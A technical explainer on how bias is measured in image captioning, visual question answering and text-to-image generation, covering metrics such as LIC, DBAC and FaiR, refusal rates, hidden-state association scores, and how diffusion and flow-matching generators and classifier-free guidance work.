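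An ordinary captioning model had an error rate of 12.8% on a test set with about three men for every woman, and 19.3% on a set with equal numbers of each. If its error rate for each gender was the same in both sets, it was wrong about roughly 6% of the men and 32% of the women, a gap that is hard to see from the overall rate on the first set.

Some of these errors may be cases where the model's output differs from an annotator's guess. The labels come from annotators, who sometimes wrote "man" for a snowboarder whose gender wasn't visible.

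Neutral captions also make the error rate hard to interpret. Suppose a model captions 100 photographs of women and writes "person" 80 times, "woman" 10 times and "man" 10 times. Its error rate is 10%, but half of the captions that name a gender are wrong. A study should therefore also report how often captions mention gender. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) call this the reveal rate in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*. They tested six newer models on single-person COCO photographs and found that the error rates for men and women differed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

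A model can also name the right gender for the wrong reason, for example by writing "man" because there is a laptop on the desk. To check for this, Burns and colleagues computed a heat map of how much each pixel influenced the gender word and tested whether the map's highest point fell on the person.

### Gender in the rest of the caption

Captions can name the right gender and still describe men and women differently. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, replaced every gender word with a neutral marker and trained a classifier to guess the person's gender from the remaining words. If the classifier guesses better than chance, the remaining words reveal gender. It gave a high "female" score to a caption about someone in a white dress holding an umbrella.

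Their measure, LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning), gives each caption the classifier's confidence if its guess is right and zero if it is wrong. The average over the model's captions is LIC_M, the average over human captions of the same photographs is LIC_D, and

LIC = LIC_M − LIC_D

If there were equal numbers of men and women and the words carried no gender information, the classifier would be right half the time with a confidence of 0.5, so LIC_M would be 0.25, or 25 on the published scale. Human captions scored about 39, so they reveal gender too, partly because the men and women in the photographs wear and do different things. Subtracting LIC_D is meant to remove the part of the score that comes from those differences.

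Burns and colleagues trained a captioning model, Equalizer, to base gender words on a person's appearance instead of the setting. Compared with the same captioner without this training, Equalizer cut the gender error rate from 12.9% to 7.7%, but its LIC rose from 7.2 to 11.8. It named the right gender more often but also added more words typical of that gender, sometimes for things that weren't in the picture.

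LIC scores depend on the network used to read the captions. With a recurrent network trained from scratch, all nine captioning models scored above zero, meaning their captions leaked more than human-written ones. With a fine-tuned version of BERT, a pretrained language model, the simplest captioner's score fell from 3.7 to −0.8. Hirota and colleagues still consider the measure robust because the same models ranked first and last with each network.

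LIC also can't show where a bias comes from. If a model writes "a woman is holding a knife", it may have written "woman" because it detected a knife, or "knife" because it detected a woman. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, separate the two directions with a measure called DBAC. For the effect of gender on objects they hide the gender words, and for the effect of objects on gender they hide the object words. In each case a classifier predicts what they hid, and its accuracy, adjusted for how common the object and gender are, gives a score ω. They then compare the model's captions (M) with human ones (H):

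DBAC = (ω_M − ω_H) / (ω_M + ω_H)

In one test, researchers gradually covered the people in the photographs, so that BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, had to infer gender from the surroundings. The object-to-gender score rose steadily from 10 to 33 out of a possible 100, while LIC went from 11 to 9, back to 11, and then to 0.

The two measures give conflicting results on whether captioning models amplify bias. Every model tested amplified bias when measured by LIC with the recurrent network. When measured by DBAC, all 13 models tested had less gender-to-object bias than the human captions, but 8 had more object-to-gender bias. DBAC approximates the probability of the whole caption with the probability of the object. The sign of either score is therefore weak evidence by itself, and comparisons between models are more reliable. On both measures, for example, Equalizer's captions tie other words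 more closely to gender than a similar captioner's do.

### Ambiguous questions and Melange

A question about a picture can test for stereotypes if the picture doesn't contain the answer. BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering), a widely used text-only test, applies the same idea to written scenarios. In one, a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, and the model is asked who the secretary was. The text doesn't identify the secretary, so the correct answer is "unknown".

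In *Melange*, Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026) turned such scenarios into pictures. They used an image generator to make the background and the two people separately, then combined them. The two people match in apparent age, gender and race, except for the attribute under test. The benchmark has 12,640 scenarios in seven categories, including disability and religion, with ten images each.

The researchers tested 23 open models in three settings. In the text-only setting, the model reads a description that names both people's groups. In the image-only setting, it gets the picture and the question, and the options are the person on the left, the person on the right, and "unknown". The third setting adds a neutral description of the scene. The score, FaiR, is the share of "unknown" answers:

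FaiR = number of "unknown" answers / number of questions

Models with about 27 billion parameters or more scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on text alone, except for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which scored 0.886. With images, the same models scored between 0.38 and 0.85. All 23 models scored lower with images, by 0.291 on average.

| Model | Text only | Image only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.950 | 0.852 | −0.098 |
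| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 0.917 | 0.785 | −0.132 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.938 | 0.800 | −0.137 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.886 | 0.599 | −0.287 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.956 | 0.542 | −0.414 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.909 | 0.384 | −0.525 |

Size alone doesn't explain the drop. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, larger models had smaller drops, but the largest InternVL3.5 model tested had the largest drop of all. Rezaei and colleagues suspect that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, handle images less well. They base this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose drop was three times as large as that of its dense counterpart. However, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B is also a mixture-of-experts model, and it had the smallest drop in its family.

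The models could tell the two people apart. When asked directly which person looked wealthier, older and so on, seven of them answered correctly between 90.5% and 93.1% of the time. LLaVA-OneVision-7B got 92.6% of these direct questions right but chose "unknown" for fewer than a tenth of the ambiguous questions.

Something other than the switch to images may explain part of the drop. Unlike wording such as "the person on the left," the text version's scenario and answer options name the groups, which may help a model recognize that the question is about stereotypes. Some models may also have been trained on BBQ's published questions.

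FaiR measures how often a model declines to guess, not which way it guesses. A model that picks one of the two people at random scores 0 even though it favours neither group, while a model that answers "unknown" 90% of the time scores 0.90 even if all its guesses follow the stereotype. The study therefore also reports how often a guess matches the stereotype. The stereotyped answer depends on the question. For an age stereotype, it is the older person when the question is "Who is out of touch with modern times?" and the younger one when it is "Who is up to date?" A count that ignores this reversal comes out near 50% even for a heavily stereotyped model. When the count accounts for it, 72.5% of guesses matched the stereotype in the image-only setting and 85.3% in the text-only setting.

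If f is the share of "unknown" answers and a is the share of the remaining answers that match the stereotype, stereotyped answers exceed counter-stereotyped ones by (1 − f)(2a − 1) as a share of all questions. With f = 0.5 and a = 0.725, the excess is 22.5%.

### Open-ended writing

Multiple-choice questions detect only the stereotypes that their author thought of. Asking the model for a story about the person in a picture can reveal others, but stories are harder to score.

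In *VLBiasBench*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) first asked models to imagine a story based on an image, but most wrote a plain caption. The researchers then used a much more leading prompt, which told the model to consider the person's race and to write with some emotional tendency. Their results therefore show what a model writes when prompted this way, which may differ from what an ordinary user gets.

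One method scores each story with VADER, a word-based tool that rates text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and averages the scores for each group. The bias score is the difference between the highest and lowest group averages. This difference tends to grow with the number of groups, even if the variation between them is random. Sentiment scores also fail to detect flattering stereotypes, since a story about a caring nurse and one about a brilliant engineer are both positive.

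For stories about professions, they also compute how strongly each word leans towards one gender:

b = cos(w, she − he)

Here w, "she" and "he" are word embeddings, and a positive value means the word leans towards women. The researchers leave out words with a weak lean because they would pull every story's average towards zero. The embeddings have their own biases, so the score partly reflects those too.

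### When a refusal looks fair

A model that answers "unknown" to everything would get a perfect FaiR score. The check on whether models can tell the people apart rules out poor vision as the reason for "unknown" answers, but it doesn't rule out a habit of declining to answer. Adding questions that the picture does answer would address this. BBQ has such questions, and Rezaei and colleagues list their absence from Melange as a limitation.

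Refusals are common on other benchmarks too. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, sampled 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks that ask about a person's job, character or similar attributes. Five models refused between 35% and 100% of the prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at least 81% on every benchmark, and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B refused 90% or more on three of the four. The researchers counted any answer that can't be used to compare groups as a refusal. An answer that would score as fair on Melange could therefore count as a refusal here.

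Suppose a researcher shows a model 1,000 photographs of women and 1,000 of men and asks whether each person is a CEO or a secretary. The model refuses 95% of the time for both groups. Of the 50 answers it gives for each group, 40 are "secretary" for women and 10 for men. The gap is 3 percentage points over all photographs (4% against 1%) and 60 points among the answers (80% against 20%). The first figure describes what users currently see, and the second is a better guide to what they would see if a reworded prompt got past the refusals. A study should report both figures and the refusal rate for each group, because refusing more often for one group is itself a difference in treatment.

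Hirota, Boone and colleagues avoid the problem by asking about something else. The prompt says that the user has attached their photo, then gives a task unrelated to it. None of the five models refused any of the sampled prompts. There are three tasks:

- The model writes a story about an imaginary person, and a language model extracts the character's job, personality and other traits.
- It explains a college-level term, and a language model judges which group of users got the more technical explanation.
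- It answers multiple-choice exam questions, and the researchers compare its accuracy across groups.

For each task they compute the total variation distance between the observed distribution p and an even one q:

TVD = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

If 70% of fictional mechanics appear in stories for men and 30% in stories for women, the distance from an even split is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The published scores run from 0 to 100.

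All 20 models treated users differently. GPT-4o made its characters mechanics more often for male users and nurses more often for female users. In the story task, gender scores ranged from 14.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 48.0 for InternVL3.5-14B. The four proprietary models averaged 19.0 across gender and race, compared with 29.3 for the open models. All four date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may differ. Models' scores on different tasks were at most weakly correlated, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21.

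Small scores are harder to interpret, because two random groups of users would also get slightly different answers. For technical explanations, all 20 models had racial scores between 3.8 and 6.4. Shuffling the group labels, as in the study of faces and occupations, would show how much of these scores is due to chance.

The method measures how a model treats its user, whereas the older benchmarks measure what it assumes about a stranger in a photograph. It avoids refusals but doesn't show what the model would have said about that stranger.

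### Probabilities behind the words

The model computes the probabilities for the next token from a hidden state. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) writes this step as

p(next token | v, x, text so far) = softmax(φ(h))

where v is the image, x is the prompt, h is the last layer's hidden state at the latest position, and φ is the layer that turns h into one number for each vocabulary entry.

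The method used to pick each word from the model's probabilities can hide or exaggerate a preference, such as for "he" over "she" or "doctor" over "nurse". Suppose that at the same point in its answer to each of 100 similar photographs, the model gives "he" a probability of 0.06 and "she" 0.02, a ratio of 3 to 1. Always taking the likelier pronoun produces 100 "he" and no "she", which exaggerates the preference. Sampling between the two pronouns in proportion to their probabilities produces about 75 "he" and 25 "she". If "the" has a probability of 0.50 and the model always writes its likeliest word, neither pronoun appears at that point and the preference is hidden.

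The logarithm of the ratio directly measures how strong the preference is. It is 1.10 here, but would be only 0.05 if the probabilities were 0.021 and 0.020, even though "he" is the more likely pronoun in both cases.

VisoGender, a set of about 700 photographs of people at work, applies this idea to pronouns. The model gets a photograph and an unfinished phrase such as "The doctor and", and the researcher compares the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word. VisoGender's resolution bias, as described in *Mapping Bias in Vision Language Models* (Sasse, Chen and colleagues, 2024), is the accuracy for women minus the accuracy for men in each occupation, averaged over all occupations. A model that scores +0.4 for nurses and −0.4 for engineers favours the stereotyped pronoun in both jobs but averages zero, so researchers should also report the score for each occupation.

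A multiple-choice test usually uses the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B and C, and a model may prefer one letter regardless of the answer it labels. In Melange, the average score was 0.667 when "unknown" was option C and 0.609 when it was option A. The effect largely cancels out because "unknown" appears about equally often in each position, but a test that always put it last would make models look fairer.

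Scores on some benchmarks also barely depend on the images. Sasse and colleagues tested models with and without them. On VLStereoSet, which asks a model to choose between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped captions, adding the image reduced the bias score by only about 5 points for three of the models. On PATA, another set of captioned scenes, accuracy with the image stayed the same or fell. A score from either benchmark reflects the language model and the wording of the captions more than how the model responds to people in photographs.

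### Examples in the prompt

Like Flamingo, many newer models accept a few solved examples before the real question, a method called in-context learning. Xiang and colleagues gave six models up to eight examples showing only men, only women, equal numbers of both, or a random selection. They subtracted the error rate for women from the error rate for men, so a negative value means the model does better on men.

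Giving a model examples of one gender usually moved its result towards that gender. On VisoGender photographs with one person, MiniCPM-o 2.6's result went from −27.5 without examples to +27.2 with eight examples of women. The shift came mostly from extra mistakes on the other gender. On photographs with two people, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of women after eight examples of men, but for 9.7% after eight examples of women. Copying could explain much of this, since a model whose prompt contains "his" eight times may well continue with "his".

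The effect was much smaller in captions. Phi-3.5-vision misnamed 2.25% of women after examples of men and 0.79% after examples of women. Standard scores for caption quality hardly changed, so a developer who tracks only those would miss the shift.

Choosing examples by similarity to the new photograph didn't help either. The pool of COCO examples had twice as many men as women, and the selected examples also skewed male.

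When the models answered general questions about pictures, the gender of the examples made almost no difference. Xiang and colleagues conclude that examples affect gender bias only when the task's output involves gendered language. The results aren't fully comparable, because they scored captions and pronouns on whether they named the right gender but scored these answers on general correctness. They also ran this test on only three of the six models.

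Even without examples in the prompt, results varied by task. Phi-3.5-vision had a gap of −0.1 points on COCO captions and +13.0 on VisoGender pronouns for photographs with one person. A bias result for an image-to-text model should therefore be reported with the task and the full prompt, including any examples.

### Association tests on hidden states

An association test on CLIP compares one vector per photograph with one vector per phrase. An image-to-text model has no single vector for a photograph. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens and 32 layers, which gives 18,432 vectors for one photograph. If a researcher tested all of them at the 5% level, about 920 would look significant by chance.

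The vectors also depend on the wording of the prompt and on whether it comes before the image. In any model trained only to write text, the cosine between an image token and a word may mean little. A researcher has to choose the layer, position, prompt and method of comparison, preferably in advance, and show that the score detects gender.

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) designed a score for this purpose, the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*. Computing it takes four steps.

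1. Collect equal numbers of male and female words, such as "father" and "mother", and embed them with the model itself.
2. Take the vector of each image token at a given layer and project it into the same space as the words, using an existing method called LatentLens.
3. Find the 20 nearest words. The token's score is the average of their labels, with +1 for a female word and −1 for a male one.
4. Average the 5% of tokens with the strongest scores, whether positive or negative.

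The LALS score was close to zero for scenes without people, and it picked out the man and the woman when both were in a kitchen. Shuffling the male and female labels removed 98% of the signal. On ambiguous pictures, LALS correlated only moderately (0.52) with a separately trained classifier.

The researchers then generated more than 800 pictures of people working in 15 occupations, with each person's gender hidden. Three of the four models almost always described these people in gender-neutral terms, but the fourth, LLaVA-1.6, sometimes called them men. When asked to guess the person's gender in one word, the models mostly answered "male", even for jobs that women usually hold. The table gives the percentage of "male" guesses.

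| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Florist | 66% | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Nurse | 87% | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

The hidden states did not always match these guesses. For firefighters, the image tokens leaned male from the early layers to the last. For nurses and makeup artists, the tokens leaned female throughout, most strongly about three-quarters of the way through the network. For florists and hairdressers, the tokens leaned female in the middle layers, but this lean collapsed towards the end, and the models answered "male". No occupation had male-leaning middle layers and mostly "female" answers.

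Pink scrubs also more than doubled a nurse's female lean compared with blue ones. An earlier version of Qwen2-VL, without instruction tuning, showed a milder late collapse, so instruction tuning probably strengthened the pattern rather than creating it. When the model received only the name of a female-stereotyped job, without a picture, the female lean grew in the late layers instead.

The layer-by-layer scores alone don't establish that the late layers act as a filter that suppresses female associations before the model answers, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe them. The model computes its answer from the last position in the sequence and never uses the image tokens' vectors from the final layer, so a drop in female associations at that layer can't affect the answer. LatentLens may also work better at some layers than at others, and the researchers haven't tested how much this affects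 their scores.

Their interventions are stronger evidence that the middle layers matter. Removing a gender direction from the image tokens in those layers made "female" answers less common. Adding a female direction changed a default answer from "male" to "female", while adding a comparable random vector did not. A developer who reuses these middle-layer vectors for image search or automated screening could therefore pass on gender associations that never appear in the model's answers.

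## How does a text-to-image generator work?

Most text-to-image generators start from random noise and turn it into a picture that fits the prompt. Different noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so bias in these models is a property of the whole range of pictures they can generate for a prompt. That range depends on the training data, the text encoder, the network that removes the noise, and the settings and software used with them.

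### Compressing the picture first

Early diffusion models worked directly on pixels, which was slow. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues put the training time for the most powerful ones at 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. Much of that computing went into details too fine for people to notice. Their solution, latent diffusion, compresses the picture, then adds and removes noise only in the compressed version, called the latent.

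The compressor is an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. Its encoder turns a picture into a latent, and its decoder turns the latent back into a picture. Training penalises visible differences between the original and the reconstruction. Another network scores how real each patch looks, which discourages blur. Developers can train the autoencoder once and reuse it for several generators.

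The encoder in the original Stable Diffusion shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers per position, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values. Its latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 values, which is 48 times fewer.

The compression loses some information. A face 40 pixels wide covers only 5 by 5 positions in the latent, or 100 numbers, and the decoder fills in the rest. CompVis lists both the lossy autoencoder and badly drawn faces among the model's limitations. In a bias study, apparent age or gender is therefore less reliable for small background figures than for portraits.

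### Learning to remove noise

Let z be the latent of a training picture and ε a set of random numbers of the same size. Training mixes the two:

z_t = a_t z + b_t ε

The time step t determines the weights a_t and b_t, and so how much noise the mixture contains. The denoising network takes z_t, t and the encoded caption c, and outputs ε̂(z_t, c), an estimate of the noise. The loss is again the squared error of this estimate, averaged over pictures, noise and time steps.

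Stable Diffusion's denoising network is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its input in stages to capture the overall layout and then enlarges it to restore detail. The network receives the caption through cross-attention, in which each position in the image supplies a query and each token in the caption supplies a key and a value. A position whose query matches the key for "stethoscope" takes in more of that word's value.

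Rombach and colleagues trained a text encoder together with the denoising network, a U-Net. Stable Diffusion instead uses the text encoder of an existing CLIP model, ViT-L/14, and keeps it frozen. The U-Net receives one vector per token, taken before the projection into the space that CLIP shares between images and text. As with LLaVA, association tests on CLIP therefore don't examine the vectors that the model receives.

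### From a prompt to a picture

Generation takes four steps.

1. The text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors.
2. A random number generator fills a 64 by 64 by 4 latent with noise.
3. The denoising network estimates the noise in the latent, and the sampler, the procedure that uses these estimates, removes part of it. This repeats, often about 50 times, with less noise left each time.
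4. The decoder turns the finished latent into a picture in a single pass.

The network has to remove the noise in steps. It is trained to minimise squared error, which is lowest when the estimate equals the average of the possible answers. When the latent is almost pure noise, it could have come from nearly any picture that fits the prompt, so the best estimate points towards a blurred average of them. Each step rules out some of those pictures, and the estimate becomes more specific.

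If the network's estimates were perfect and the steps small enough, the pictures generated from a caption would follow the same distribution as the training pictures with that caption. For example, if 80% of the training pictures captioned "a nurse" showed women, about 80% of the generated nurses would be women. In this respect, a diffusion model resembles a language model that samples words in proportion to their probabilities. In practice, nearly every product uses guidance, which changes the distribution.

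### Classifier-free guidance

Unguided pictures often match the prompt only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual remedy. During training, the developer blanks out the caption for a random share of the examples, so the same network also learns to remove noise without a prompt. During generation, the network runs twice at each step, once with the prompt c and once without it, and the sampler uses

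ε̃ = (1 + w) ε̂(z_t, c) − w ε̂(z_t)

where w is the strength of the guidance. At w = 0, this is the ordinary estimate. A higher w pushes the latent further in the direction in which the prompt changes the estimate.

Software often uses a different convention. *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) gives the formula as

ε̃ = ε̂(z_t) + s [ε̂(z_t, c) − ε̂(z_t)]

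which is the same thing with s = 1 + w. The sample code for Stable Diffusion sets s to 7.5, so w is 6.5. If the network estimates 0.4 for one number in the latent without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the guided estimate is 0.4 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 1.15. A study that reports a "guidance scale" of 1 could mean no guidance or a moderate amount, and should say which formula it used.

Ho and Salimans measured the loss of variety on ImageNet pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the distribution of generated pictures with that of real ones, so it gets worse when variety is lost. The Inception score mainly measures how easily a classifier can recognise the pictures.

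| w | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance made individual pictures easier to recognise and brought the set as a whole closer to the real distribution. More guidance kept making the pictures easier to recognise but moved the set away from the real distribution. Ho and Salimans warn that this loss of variety could do harm where parts of the data are already underrepresented.

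Their theory also gives a rough idea of how guidance could affect who appears in the pictures. In the idealised case, guidance multiplies the probability of each picture x by p(c|x)^w, where p(c|x) is the probability that the prompt c belongs to that picture. Let O be the ratio of women to men with the prompt and no guidance, and O₀ the ratio without any prompt. The guided ratio is then

O × (O/O₀)^w

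The following shares of women are calculated from that formula with invented starting values.

| Prompt | With prompt, unguided | Without prompt | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 80% | 50% | 94% | 99.6% |
| Nurse | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Doctor | 40% | 50% | 31% | 16% |
| Doctor | 40% | 30% | 51% | 72% |

Guidance exaggerates the difference between pictures made for the prompt and the model's pictures in general, so it doesn't always favour the majority. In the last row, women are a minority among doctors but more common than in the model's other pictures, so guidance increases their share.

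The formula assumes that pictures differ only in gender and that the sampler follows the ideal distribution exactly. Neither assumption holds in real guided sampling, and the ImageNet experiments covered object categories and dog breeds, not groups of people. The table is a reason to test several guidance scales, but it can't be used to predict how any particular model will behave.

### Straight paths and transformers

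Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024, replaced both the way of adding noise and the U-Net. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, trained it with rectified flow, a form of flow matching that connects the picture and the noise by a straight line:

z_t = (1 − t) z + t ε

At t = 0 this is the clean latent, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The rate of change along the line, its velocity, is ε − z. The network learns to estimate this velocity by minimising a weighted version of

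‖v̂(z_t, t, c) − (ε − z)‖²

Generation starts at t = 1 and repeatedly moves the latent a small distance Δ back along the estimated velocity, from z_t to z_t − Δ v̂. It takes several steps because at t = 1 the network can only estimate an average over all suitable pictures, so a single step would give a blur. If the network could estimate ε − z exactly at the start, one step with Δ = 1 would give the finished latent, since ε − (ε − z) = z. The model often needs fewer steps than before. With 5 steps instead of 50, the largest model's CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell by only 2.7%.

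Straight lines alone didn't make the model better. Esser and colleagues compared 61 training formulas, and plain rectified flow had a worse average rank (5.67) than the formula from the earlier latent diffusion work (2.88). Its rank improved to 1.54 when they trained more often on the middle time steps, where the mixture contains substantial amounts of both picture and noise and the velocity is hardest to estimate.

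Stable Diffusion 3 replaces the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into 2 by 2 patches and places the resulting tokens in one sequence with the prompt's tokens. Image and text tokens have separate weights but share the attention step, so each can influence the other. The representation of a word like "nurse" changes from layer to layer in response to the image, whereas in a U-Net with cross-attention the prompt's vectors stay fixed. A test of the text encoder alone therefore measures only the word's initial representation.

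The autoencoder changed too. It still shrinks each side by a factor of 8 but keeps 16 numbers per position instead of 4, which preserves more detail and reduces the compression from a factor of 48 to 12. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a latent of 128 by 128 positions and then 4,096 image tokens.

FLUX, a family of models from Black Forest Labs, also combines this kind of transformer with rectified flow, as *ConceptAttention* (2025) describes. *ConceptAttention* calls such models diffusion models for convenience, and many bias studies do the same. The difference between diffusion and rectified flow matters little for a study of finished pictures, but a method that uses the network's noise estimates needs adjusting for a network that estimates velocity.

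### Prompt encoders

CLIP was trained to match whole captions with whole images, which does little to make its text encoder preserve every detail of a long prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 combines two CLIP text encoders with T5-XXL, a 4.7-billion-parameter language model trained on text alone.

Esser and colleagues trained the generator so that users can leave out any of its three text encoders. For each training example, they dropped each encoder's output independently with a probability of 46.3%. All three were missing about 10% of the time (0.463³ ≈ 0.099), so the generator also got the training without a prompt that guidance requires. When people compared pictures made with and without the T5 encoder, those made without it won 50% of comparisons on visual appeal and 46% on following the prompt, but only 38% on rendering written text. Users with small graphics processors may well leave T5 out,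 and their version could treat a prompt about people differently from the full one.

Newer generators often use a general-purpose language model or an image-to-text model as the prompt encoder. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) describes a flow transformer paired with a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model from Mistral, which is meant to supply knowledge of the world. The smaller FLUX.2 klein 4B uses vectors from three layers of Qwen3-4B, a text-only language model, according to *FLUX.2-klein-4B-bf16*, mlx-community's model card for a version that runs on Apple computers. The documentation for another such version, *flux klein mlx*, notes that the generator Z-Image-Turbo uses the same encoder. Generators from different developers can therefore share an encoder and any bias it passes on.

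A more capable encoder doesn't guarantee that the generator will use the encoder's knowledge. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Niu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen-Image, which conditions its diffusion network on the last hidden state of a multimodal language model. Some prompts gave the number of objects as a calculation, such as 3 − 2 erasers. Qwen-Image succeeded on 13% of those with one operation. It failed every task that required following a short chain of made-up rules, for instance that "A" stands for 1 and 1 stands for a cat. Niu and colleagues conclude that such generators mostly map keywords to pictures. If that is right, a generator may still produce stereotyped pictures even if its encoder answers questions about stereotypes carefully in text.

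Image-to-text models also write some of the training captions. Captions from the web often leave out the background and the arrangement of objects, so Esser and colleagues had one such model, CogVLM, describe their training pictures. They trained on an even mix of these descriptions and the original captions. In a test with two smaller models, the mix raised the score on GenEval, a benchmark of prompt following, from 43.3% to 49.8%. But the generator can also learn any difference in how CogVLM describes men and women.

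### Generators that predict image tokens

An autoregressive image generator works like a language model whose vocabulary includes pieces of images. It also begins with a compressor, but this one replaces the vector at each position in the latent with the nearest entry in a learned list. The image becomes a sequence of entry numbers, and a transformer learns to predict each number from the prompt and the earlier numbers. It trains with the same next-token loss that image-to-text models use for words.

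OpenAI's first DALL-E (2021) represents a 256 × 256 pixel image as 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192. Each token stands for a block of 8 × 8 pixels. Stable Diffusion's latent also has one position per 8 × 8 block, but each position holds four continuous numbers instead of one token. Google's Parti (2022) scaled the autoregressive approach to 20 billion parameters, and LlamaGen (2024) applied the design of the Llama language models to image tokens.

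Rombach and colleagues object that predicting tokens one by one is practical only if the compressor leaves few of them, which loses detail. They also object that putting a two-dimensional picture into a one-dimensional order ignores much of its structure. Diffusion instead updates every position at each step.

Autoregressive generators have an advantage over diffusion models for measuring bias because they give an exact probability for any sequence of image tokens. A researcher could take a picture of a woman in a white coat and compare its probability given the prompt "a doctor" with its probability given "a nurse". However, an enormous number of sequences depict a female doctor, so estimating the probability of drawing any one of them still requires generating pictures and counting how many show women.

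The random choice of tokens makes pictures from the same prompt differ, as the starting noise does in diffusion. Guidance can also be applied to the scores for the next token. Both guidance and a lower sampling temperature make the pictures more typical but less varied.

### Open models since FLUX.2

The FLUX models are typical of open generators from 2025 and 2026. They combine an autoencoder, a transformer trained with flow matching, and a language model or image-to-text model to process the prompt. FLUX.2 dev, released in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters and accepts up to 10 reference pictures as well as text, so the same network can also edit photographs.

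FLUX 3, announced in July 2026, trains one flow-matching model on images, video and audio together. The Decoder's *Flux 3 generates videos with native audio up to 20 seconds long* describes a shared transformer with separate encoders and decoders for each medium. The training method, Self-Flow, is meant to train the network to interpret inputs as well as generate outputs. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) reports that Self-Flow produces lower generation error than ordinary flow matching. Because one model learns from all three media, what it learns about people from video can also affect its still images, so an audit of the image data alone would be incomplete.

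The open-weight version for images followed in October. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) lists the model at 5.6 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for Qwen-Image 2.1 and 12.9 billion for Krea 2, not counting text encoders. The newest release, FLUX 3.1 Image, generates a one-megapixel picture in 3 seconds, according to Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026). Companies can license its weights and train them further on their own pictures.

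| Model | Generator | Prompt encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 (2022) | U-Net, diffusion | CLIP, frozen |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | Transformer, up to 8 billion parameters, rectified flow | Two CLIP encoders and T5-XXL |
| FLUX.2 dev (2025) | Transformer, 32 billion parameters, rectified flow | 24-billion-parameter vision-language model |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B | Transformer, 4 billion parameters, rectified flow | Qwen3-4B |

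FLUX 3 Image Klein comes as a base model and a step-distilled model, which was trained further to work with fewer steps. In the published speed tests, the base model used 50 steps and the distilled model used 16. The two have different weights and may generate different people for the same prompt, so a bias study should name the exact version. The base model is intended for developers who want to train it further, and each version they produce needs its own bias test.

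### Why the same words give different pictures

A prompt doesn't specify most of a picture, so the model fills in the missing details from what it learned in training. "A doctor", for example, gives no gender, age, skin tone or country. CompVis warns that Stable Diffusion often defaults to white people and Western cultures, partly because its training captions were mostly English. Prompts in other languages also work much less well, so translating a prompt can change the quality of the picture and the people in it.

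The random seed is the number that starts the random number generator. It determines the initial noise and any noise that the sampler adds later. The same seed, prompt, model, software and settings normally produce the same picture. Changing only the seed shows how much the pictures vary for a single prompt. A picture from one seed gives very little evidence of how often the model draws women as doctors.

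The guidance scale affects how varied the generated pictures are. Some products fix it, while others, such as FLUX.2 flex, let developers choose both the scale and the number of steps. A study that pools pictures made at different scales should also report the results for each scale.

The product may also change the prompt before the generator receives it. Black Forest Labs' online service offers FLUX 3 Image Klein with "prompt upsampling", which usually means that a language model expands a short prompt into a more detailed one. People who download the weights can run the generator without this step. OpenAI's service for DALL-E 3 also rewrote prompts and returned the new wording to developers with the picture.

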